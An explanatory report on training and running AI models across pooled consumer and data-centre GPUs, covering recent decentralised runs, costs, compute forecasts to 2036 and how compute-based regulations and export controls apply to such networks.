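Participants in Covenant-72B worked through Bittensor, a network that pays its members in its own currency, TAO. Paying strangers for computation creates an incentive to cheat, for example by copying another participant's update. Covenant AI's software therefore tested a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one reduced the model's error on a small amount of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If an update helped more with the other text,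 the software gave the participant a negative score, because they had probably not done the assigned work.

The network paid participants but still attracted fewer than its developers had planned for. The run therefore needed longer to get through its text, and Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule by holding the size of the adjustments constant for 13,500 steps.

Lidin and colleagues measured a score of 67.1% for the finished Covenant-72B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. These scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the models were trained on different text. According to Import AI, Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or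 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

Covenant AI left Bittensor soon after finishing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant's founder, Samuel Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of trying to regain control over the project, and that TAO's price fell by 15%. The fall also reduced the value of the pay that participants earn in TAO. In April 2026 BlockEden.xyz reported that Covenant's former part of the network, now called Teutonic, was planning to train a model with a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of more than sixty RTX 5090s, so requiring every participant to hold a full copy would again exclude gamers.

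### Reinforcement learning with scattered machines

INTELLECT-2 involved far more machines than INTELLECT-1 because it used reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute across machines. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an already trained model from Alibaba, and more than 800 nodes generated the attempts used for training. At 16-bit precision, the model was too big for a single gaming card, but a computer with four RTX 3090s could hold it.

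When Prime Intellect launched the run, Import AI (2025) suggested that such methods could bring a new kind of developer into AI, "loose federations of organizations" that pool their computers. The participants in the large runs are more like these federations than like a crowd of gamers.

Apple computers may suit reinforcement learning better than gaming PCs. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which Macs in different places write the attempts while one data-centre GPU adjusts the model's parameters. Writing the attempts often takes more than 90% of a run's time. It requires enough memory to hold the model and the contexts of dozens of simultaneous attempts. A Mac with a large shared memory can provide that, but a gaming card usually can't. Pluralis has an interest in the result, but its reasoning is consistent with the memory limits of single cards. If reinforcement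 learning moves into homes, gaming cards may do only part of it.

### Who trained Pluralis-8B

Pluralis excluded the most powerful data-centre chips from the training of Pluralis-8B, which makes it the closest test so far of training on gamers' hardware. The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Pluralis used only its own machines for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps, then opened the run to the public. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes from 176 operators, with about 60 nodes taking part at any one time.

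The entry requirements ruled out nearly all gamers. A node needed:

- at least 24 gigabytes of VRAM
- at least 80 gigabytes of main memory
- a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second
- a network delay of 80 milliseconds or less

Only about 3% of the computers in the Steam survey have a card with that much VRAM, and most gaming computers have just 16 or 32 gigabytes of main memory. Avraham and colleagues chose the network limits after tests in which slower connections often failed to finish exchanging weights in time. They estimated that a node could need 113 to 186 megabits per second, depending on the precision of the weights it sent, which is well above a typical home upload speed of 60.

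The admitted machines were mostly unlike gaming PCs. RTX 4090s and 5090s were in 55% of the nodes, the L40S, a server card, was in 22%, and RTX 6000 Ada or RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards were in 23%. The median node had 504 gigabytes of main memory, about eight times as much as a well-equipped gaming computer, and some had as much as two terabytes. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second.

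Many of the gaming cards were therefore probably in servers. Pluralis says its runs combine home cards, machines from cloud companies and GPUs rented out by small operators. A rented machine may report the memory of a whole server that holds several cards, so the median could overstate the memory available to each card. Such a machine would still be a server, so the 55% is an upper limit on the share of nodes that were gamers' own computers.

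Gaming cards also became less common as the run went on. RTX 4090s fell from 32% of active contributor nodes in late May to 9% in late June, while RTX 5090s rose from 17% to 31%, so their combined share fell from 49% to 40%. The L40S became the most common card, at 35%.

Over five weeks, there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The run had about 60 places, so the average stay was roughly three days, including the seven hours a new node spent catching up. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the model's error rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

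Demand for places in the Pluralis run exceeded supply. Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join and refused 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full, but the requests came from just 612 internet addresses, many of which sent thousands of automatic repeat requests. Pluralis admitted 208 of these addresses at least once, usually after a wait of several hours, and never admitted the other 404. About four million Steam users have a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, so even if every applicant had been one of them, only about one in 6,500 would have applied. The run was little known outside the field, and a better-known one that paid well might attract far more applicants.

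Pluralis could not have accepted everyone without risking drift between copies and slowing the shared directory that the machines use to find each other. Lookups in the directory took nine to ten times as long once the public joined.

An earlier run, Node0-7.5B, was easier to join and had much wider participation. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, describes more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, some on connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. Exchanges often failed, and some nodes averaged their results with only a tenth of their partners. Node0 had about five times as many contributing GPUs as Pluralis-8B but did only about a nineteenth of the computation. Better methods and the length of the runs explain some of that difference, but Pluralis also made the later run more reliable by admitting fewer and better machines.

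### How much the contributors supplied

Pluralis supplied more than half of the computing power. Its software split the model into seven stages. The company ran the first and last stages entirely on its own nodes, with 8 for the first and 16 for the last. It also ran 4 nodes in each of the five middle stages, where contributors supplied the rest.

Avraham and colleagues give the total 16-bit rating of the machines in each stage, so the contributors' share can be estimated. The average in the first and last stages is 504 teraflops per node, which is the rating they give for the RTX PRO 6000. The table is based on the assumption that Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, and it applies the gaming cards' ratings to their share of the contributor nodes.

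| Source of computing power | Nodes | Rated teraflops | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis, first and last stages | 24 | 12,100 | 30% |
| Pluralis, middle stages | 20 | 10,100 | 25% |
| Contributors' workstation and server cards | about 33 | 12,600 | 32% |
| Contributors' gaming cards | about 27 | 5,000 | 13% |

Gaming cards thus supplied about an eighth of the total, though they made up nearly half of the contributor nodes. The public's share was smaller at the start. On 19 May, shortly before most contributors joined, the run's dashboard showed Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power.

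The contributors' machines also spent more time waiting. GPUs in the middle stages were busy 42% to 50% of the time, compared with 87% in the first stage and 81% in the last. A card's rated speed did not reliably predict how much text it processed. The L40S processed the most, ahead of the RTX PRO 6000, which has a 39% higher rating. Contributors with the longest network delays processed about 40% less than those with the shortest, but most of the distant nodes were consumer cards and most of the nearby ones were server cards, so the data don't separate the effects of distance and hardware. Bandwidth above the entry requirement made no difference.

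The run also relied on Pluralis, whose 745 coordinating programs carried the intermediate results from stage to stage and whose nodes alone averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was "not decentralized". They present it as a step towards models that no single party holds in full, so that the value of a model stays with those who trained it. In this run, however, Pluralis had nodes in every stage and regularly saved copies of them, so it held the whole model. In September the company tested a partial remedy in Pluralis-13B, in which the participants' machines passed intermediate results directly to each other.

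### What 63% of an H100 baseline amounts to

The Pluralis-8B run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per second for every teraflop of the pooled machines' combined rating. A conventional run of a similar model on eight H100s processed 6.74 per teraflop. Avraham and colleagues put the pooled run's efficiency at 63% of that baseline, a strong result for machines that shared no fast network and repeatedly dropped out.

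The figure measures speed, not how much the model learned from each token. The data-centre reference run, which used the same compression methods, had a slightly lower training error but lasted only 27,000 steps. Pluralis-8B stopped well before the end of its 154,900-step training schedule. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to a model towards zero by the end of training, which improves the finished model, but at step 60,000 they were still more than 60% of their maximum size. The model's final quality is therefore a poor measure of what the method could achieve.

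The pooled machines had a combined rating of 39,749 teraflops, the same as 40 H100s. At 63% efficiency, they did the work of about 25. Based on the shares in the table, the contributors accounted for roughly 11 of those and the gaming cards for three, or fewer if the gaming cards waited more than average. Renting 25 H100s for the same 40 days would have cost about $96,000 at $4 an hour each, the price Luo and colleagues gave for the slightly better H200.

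The Pluralis-8B run was tiny compared with what the largest data centres can do. The largest one known has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rating, these chips do 5.9 × 10^20 operations a second, so they would take 52 seconds to do the 3.08 × 10^22 operations in Pluralis-8B and about 13 minutes to do those in Covenant-72B. These times are only a rough comparison of capacity, because the 60,000 training steps in Pluralis-8B have to follow one another and no data centre could finish them in under a minute. The gap has widened quickly. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would have needed a little over four minutes for Pluralis-8B.

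### Serving large models from many machines

Pooled machines can split a model that is too big for any one card, or each machine can run a full copy of a smaller model and serve different users.

Petals, released in 2022 by a group of academic and industry researchers, is the best-known network that splits models among volunteers' computers. Its developers reported up to six tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to four for Falcon 180B. That is about as fast as people read, and much faster than a single gaming card that has to keep fetching such a model from main memory. But better small models have removed much of the reason to use a slow network. An RTX 5090 can produce about 100 tokens per second by itself when running Qwen3.8 27B, a far better model than Llama 2 70B or Falcon 180B.

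Delay matters less when nobody is waiting for the answer. In 2025 Prime Intellect used pooled machines for SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate worked solutions for training other models. The project used more than a thousand GPUs, from RTX 4090s to data-centre chips, to produce about four million solutions with a large DeepSeek model. Epoch AI notes that it split the model across machines in a pipeline, which can do a lot of work over slow connections if many problems are in progress at once.

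Newer software is designed for machines that belong to one person or a group who trust each other. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program that combines the graphics cards and memory of several computers. For each request, the program runs the model locally, passes the request to another machine or splits the model among several. McKelvey works for the company whose networking software the program uses. An office with five gaming PCs could use such a system to run a model too large for any one of them, and the delays would be far shorter on a local network than across the internet.

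### Renting out a gaming card

The most promising use for a pool of gaming PCs is running a complete copy of a model on each card, because the cards don't have to communicate. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Salad let owners rent out their cards. The Tom's Hardware article *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* compares newer ventures to Airbnb and calls their profitability unproven.

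Such a service could compete if we count only hardware costs. An RTX 5090 running the 17-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8 27B has room for 22 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. It can read the model and all 22 contexts about 60 times a second, which gives a total of 1,330 tokens per second. The table compares this with data-centre chips running the 27-gigabyte version. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier table of token costs, with every chip in constant use.

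| Chip | Conversations at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 | 22 | 1,330 | 3.0 cents |
| RTX 5090 at $6,200 | 22 | 1,330 | 5.5 cents |
| H100 at $26,000 | 88 | 3,700 | 6.4 cents |
| GB300 at $42,000 | 450 | 12,600 | 3.1 cents |

At its launch price, the gaming card costs half as much per token as the H100 and about the same as the GB300. Its cheap memory bandwidth and the smaller file keep the cost down.

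Owners who already have the card for games need only cover the electricity, which is 1.8 cents per million tokens. If competition drove the price down to the GB300's 3.1 cents, they would earn about 6 cents an hour, or $180 a year for eight busy hours every night, before the network took its share. At the $3 that hosting companies now charge, early participants could earn much more. Finding enough customers is harder, because demand is lowest at night, when most gamers' cards are free, unless the customers live in other time zones. Cards with 16 gigabytes or less have little or no room for batches with a model of this size.

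### Privacy and trust

A customer also has to trust the owner of the card. To run a model, a computer needs the text in readable form, so whoever controls the computer can copy every prompt and answer. Splitting the model across machines doesn't solve this. Petals' developers warned that volunteers who hold the first layers could reconstruct a user's text from the intermediate results. Some data-centre chips, including the H100, can keep data encrypted while they work on it, so even the machine's owner can't read it, but GeForce cards lack this feature. Methods that compute directly on encrypted text are still far too slow for large models.

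These networks are therefore best suited to work that isn't confidential, such as generating training data or processing public documents. Businesses with sensitive data have some of the strongest reasons to avoid big AI companies, but they have even more reason not to send that data to strangers' gaming PCs. They can buy their own hardware instead.

Cheating is easier to deal with. An owner who is paid per token could save money by secretly running a smaller model or returning nonsense. For INTELLECT-2 and SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect required each machine to send a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate results along with the text. A checker runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is much faster than generating the text, because the checker can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

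Checking a training update is harder because there is no single right answer to compare it with. Covenant AI's software could only estimate whether an update helped. In Node0, according to Snewin, Pluralis checked that participants were running the right program but had only weak protection against someone who sent back random numbers. Pluralis-8B added signed credentials so the company could identify and exclude participants who misbehaved. Such controls make an open network safer, but they also let one company decide who may take part.

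## Forecasts to 2036 and the regulations that depend on them

In December 2025 Epoch AI forecast that pooled training was unlikely to catch up with the largest company runs before 2030. A year later, the largest known company run is still about 2,000 times as large as the largest pooled one. By 2036 a huge network of gaming cards might train a model with more computation than any company has yet used, but the companies would probably be far ahead by then.

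### Epoch AI's forecast

The largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year according to Epoch AI. The largest company runs had grown about 5-fold a year, so the pooled runs were gaining on them by a factor of four each year. The pooled runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the run behind Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. At that rate, they would catch up with the largest company runs in about five years. Epoch AI estimated five and a half years, which would be mid-2031.

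Epoch AI doubted that the trend would last that long, because pooled projects would run out of hardware first. It estimated how much hardware they could attract from the examples of Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home's peak speed was enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations. Bitcoin's mining equipment cost about $30 billion, enough to buy AI chips for a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concluded that pooled networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their size, which, with longer runs, would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much computation.

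Epoch AI also wrote that rapid growth could continue for three to six years, which doesn't fit its other figures. At growth of 20 times a year, even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. By then the frontier, growing 5 times a year, would be almost 100 times larger than in 2025, and the pooled runs would still be about 20 times smaller than the frontier. Correcting the error therefore strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion.

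### The forecast after one year

Growth of 20 times a year has not continued. Epoch AI put the biggest pooled runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 operations, though the 6ND rule gives only 2.9 × 10^23 for the largest of them, Consilience. At 20 times a year, even the lower figure would have grown to almost 6 × 10^24 by December 2026. The largest run since then is Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues trained with about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twelfth of that amount. Covenant-72B used eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 did in late 2024, so the record has grown by a factor of about 2.8 a year over two years.

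Later projects trained models with more parameters but used much less computation. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a 100-billion-parameter model trained by the company Macrocosmos, which stopped the run after 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used about 6.6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total.

The trillion-parameter run planned on Covenant's former network had not appeared by August either. The network had released a model with 10 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a model card posted by greyAll, describes a successor with 110 billion parameters whose training had not begun. This mixture-of-experts model uses about 7.3 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 11 trillion training tokens to exceed the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

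One year is a short test of a forecast, since a single well-funded training run could multiply the record for training compute. The known record has grown more slowly than expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data. That is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, released more than a year earlier. But the database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, so the true record may be higher.

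### How long companies can keep growing

Companies have increased the computation in their training runs by using more chips, better chips and more time. Epoch AI estimates that without longer runs, computation would have grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year instead of 5. It expects runs to stop getting longer soon, because a developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated methods and hardware. It suggests that overall growth could therefore slow after 2027.

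Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. That would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. However, the delay applies mainly to a company's total stock of chips, and the company can devote a larger share of that stock to one training run.

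The leading companies can likewise take a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a few years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the industry each year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling their capacity, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from about a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

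*Slowdown After 2028* argues for a sharper change, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly starting between 2027 and 2029. Progress that took six years would then take 20 to 25, and annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 1.6-fold.

These estimates give very different sizes for the largest training run in 2036. If the largest run grows by a factor of 5 each year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it will reach 9 × 10^33 operations. Completing a run of that size in 100 days would take about a trillion GB300s, drawing about 1,500 terawatts. The world uses about 20 terawatts across all forms of energy, so the run would be impossible even with chips fifty times as efficient. If growth instead slows to a factor of 1.6 each year after 2028, the largest run in 2036 will use about 10^30 operations, which is about a thousand times as many as GPT-6 Astra and much more believable.

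### Three possible networks of gaming cards

How large a run gamers could manage depends on the number of cards, their speed, the hours they work and how much of that work improves the model:

useful operations = cards × rated speed × working time × useful share

Steam users' graphics cards with at least 16 gigabytes of memory average about 112 teraflops at 16-bit precision. The three scenarios multiply this figure by 9, 16 and 54, which are the gains over ten years at the growth rates discussed earlier. The highest growth rate comes from data-centre chips and is probably too high for gaming cards.

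The number of cards is harder to predict. The cautious scenario has 10,000 cards, about six times as many as contributed to Node0. The middle scenario has 280,000, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives as the approximate peak number of graphics cards on Folding@home. The ambitious scenario has 5 million, similar to Ethereum's network at its height.

The estimates of the useful share start from Pluralis-8B, which averaged 24% of its machines' rated speed. Epoch AI's rough rule for the efficiency lost by training separate copies lowers this to 10% with 100 copies and 4% with 10,000. The ambitious scenario assumes that researchers eliminate this loss. Every run lasts 100 days.

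| | Cautious | Middle | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 10,000 | 280,000 | 5 million |
| Average rated speed (teraflops) | 1,000 | 1,800 | 6,000 |
| Hours per day | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Useful share of rated speed | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Useful operations | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^28 |
| Times smaller than the frontier, if growth slows | 900,000 | 4,600 | 16 |
| Times smaller than the frontier, at 5 times a year | 8 billion | 42 million | 150,000 |

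The cautious network does only slightly more computation than Covenant-72B took in 2026, and the middle network does about a quarter of what GPT-6 Astra took. The ambitious network does 66 times as much as GPT-6 Astra took but still falls short of the slower frontier forecast. To match that forecast, it would need about 80 million cards, over five times the number of cards with at least 16 gigabytes of memory that Steam users now have.

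Of the four inputs, the number of cards matters most, varying by a factor of 500 between the cautious and ambitious scenarios. Speed and useful share each vary by a factor of six, and hours by a factor of three. A project would therefore grow more by recruiting owners than by waiting for better cards. The growth of the frontier matters even more, because the two projections for 2036 differ by a factor of about 9,000.

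All three scenarios optimistically assume that the model fits in the participants' memory, that home connections keep up with faster cards, and that a single project recruits everyone. The middle scenario's assumption about copies is also optimistic, since dividing 280,000 cards among only 100 copies would spread each copy over 2,800 homes.

The share of AI computing that gamers could supply is also likely to fall. If they keep spending the same amount and speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, their capacity will grow 32% a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that AI chip capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even if that capacity keeps growing at the latest year's slower rate of 2.6-fold, gamers' cards would fall from about 12% of data-centre capacity to 6% by late 2027.

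### When today's best models could run at home

People can run a model at home without coordinating with other card owners, so forecasts of home use depend on how quickly developers can fit a given ability into a small model. Larger training runs at companies help with this, because developers use large models to train small ones. Fast growth in those runs can therefore improve home models while leaving training on pooled consumer cards further behind.

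The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough estimate of when a model that runs on a single card will match the best current models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. If single-card models stay six months to a year behind the frontier, one should reach that score between spring and late 2027. A second estimate starts from the small Qwen 3.5 model, which scored 144.9 in February 2026. If small models gain 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the best models, one would reach 174 in about March 2028.

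Extending this to 2036 is only valid if small models can keep learning whatever large ones learn. At some point a small model's size must limit how many facts it can store, although a card with more memory would raise that limit by fitting a larger model. The forecast also depends on companies continuing to publish strong small models. Kryś and colleagues think some of today's providers of open models might stop, and gamers could do little about it if pooled training remained far behind.

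### Idle cards or linked data centres

Advocates of pooled training expect high demand to bring idle hardware into use. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) argues that the usual picture of a race between the United States and China leaves out a third competitor. There is some evidence of scarcity. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI reported that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May 2026. Higher prices would give gamers more reason to rent out their cards, though mainly to run models rather than train them.

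Cruz makes an economic case for pooled training itself. Orion-100B was trained on 48 A100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chips of 2020, spread across five data centres, at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one place. Each copy of the model needed 16 A100s, which together cost about $20 an hour to rent, while a server good enough for Covenant-72B cost about $50. Using the A100s lowers the price of taking part, but it doesn't make the computing cheaper. The 16 A100s have a combined 16-bit rating of about 5,000 teraflops and the server about 18,000, so a dollar rents about 250 teraflops for an hour with the A100s and 360 with the server. Macrocosmos plans to add gaming cards only after it has made the system work with mixed, interruptible and untrusted machines.

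Other analysts expect companies to be the main users of long-distance training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run divided among 23 sites beside American power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would use data parallelism and synchronise after every batch. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process and 0.22 seconds to synchronise, so distance would add at most 5% to the training time. The links would carry 6 million gigabits per second, a hundred million times a typical home upload speed. They would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

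Such a run on 2025 hardware would do 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, nearly as many as 5 million gaming cards would do in the ambitious scenario for 2036. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. Linked sites need permits in several states, have more points of failure and can't use training methods that require constant communication.

Companies had begun to link data centres by 2025. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who put Microsoft's contracts for fibre between its sites at more than $10 billion. In the same article, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, called the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier training runs.

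Large companies also have far more money. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main start-ups in pooled training had raised about $145 million in total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it spends $145 million in less than a day and a half. Kryś and colleagues also point out that large companies can quickly adopt any invention that makes pooled training more efficient.

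Import AI describes a future between these positions, in which many of the models on people's own devices come from pooled training, while most cloud AI uses companies' private models. This seems possible even if pooled runs stay thousands of times smaller than frontier runs, because models for home use are small. But pooled projects would have to compete with companies such as Alibaba that give away good small models.

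### Rules that rely on large, visible training runs

Several laws use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

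These thresholds apply wherever the training happens, and pooled runs may reach them long before they match the size of frontier runs. Training Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European limit. Because the laws count all operations, useful or not, the network in the cautious forecast for 2036 would reach 7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European limit. The network in the middle forecast would reach 5 × 10^26 and exceed both thresholds, even though frontier runs would be thousands of times larger.

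Regulators may have changed the thresholds by then. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If governments raise the thresholds as the largest training runs grow, pooled runs will probably stay below them. If they leave the thresholds unchanged, they will have many more developers to supervise, including some loose groups of volunteers.

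Rules about data centres depend more directly on location. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could do 10^20 operations per second and had internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Gamers' cards together have nearly fifty times the computing capacity of the order's threshold, but such a rule would not cover them because they are not in one building and their links are far slower.

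For now, most AI computing is easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Because of this concentration, the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about long-distance training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data centres for a frontier training run, even when several sites were counted together, and governments could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of capacity. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument, because it needs less communication and so depends less on huge sites and new fibre.

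### What pooled training would change for regulators

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which a single organisation runs several data centres, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the computers and no central organisation coordinates the work. Policymakers often confuse the two. A regulator can give orders to a company however many sites it has, but a fully decentralised network might have nobody in charge.

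No such network existed when they wrote in 2025, and companies have still backed the public runs since then. Pluralis, for instance, supplied more than half of the computing power for Pluralis-8B and decided who could join, so a government that wanted to stop the run would have known whom to contact. Most pooled projects also publish their parameter and token counts, so outsiders can estimate how much computation the training used. For some company models, Epoch AI has had to estimate it from benchmark scores.

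A network without a coordinator would be harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues note that people in the field know about this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. Kryś and colleagues also expect large training runs to become harder to recognise when developers don't need all their chips in one place. They recommend that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and share information, and that researchers find better ways to monitor workloads.

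They don't think pooled training makes export controls pointless, because whoever has more and better chips still has an advantage, even if pooling changes how people can combine them. They suggest that controls focus more on memory bandwidth and the links between chips within a machine, since these matter for large-scale training.

Epoch AI's forecast leads to a similar view of the near future, describing pooled training as setting a minimum size for the models that governments can effectively regulate by supervising data centres. If pooled networks can train a model of a certain size, data-centre rules alone can't control models of that size or smaller. Training larger models would still require a company with large facilities.

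Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. It could reduce the power of a few companies. It could also let people train models on private data, such as conversations or records from their cars, without handing the data over, and let countries cooperate while keeping their data within their borders.

### What capable home models would change

Rules on training have little effect on a model once its parameters are public, because anyone can keep a copy. Kryś and colleagues argue that publication doesn't immediately spread the model's abilities everywhere, since running a powerful model on a large scale still takes expensive computers, most of them in data centres where governments can intervene. This is true of the largest open models but not of those that fit on a gaming card, which need a data centre only if someone wants to run thousands of copies at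 once.

Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a test by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 is more than ten times too large for an RTX 5090. But small models have often matched the benchmark scores of much larger ones within a year, so regulators can't assume that such abilities will stay in data centres.

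Kryś and colleagues therefore support more research on making society resilient to widely available AI. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and people can develop good enough defences in the meantime. Delivering security fixes faster is an obvious defence against the Firefox attacks. If home models are only six months to a year behind, software companies and governments have about that long to prepare for each new ability.
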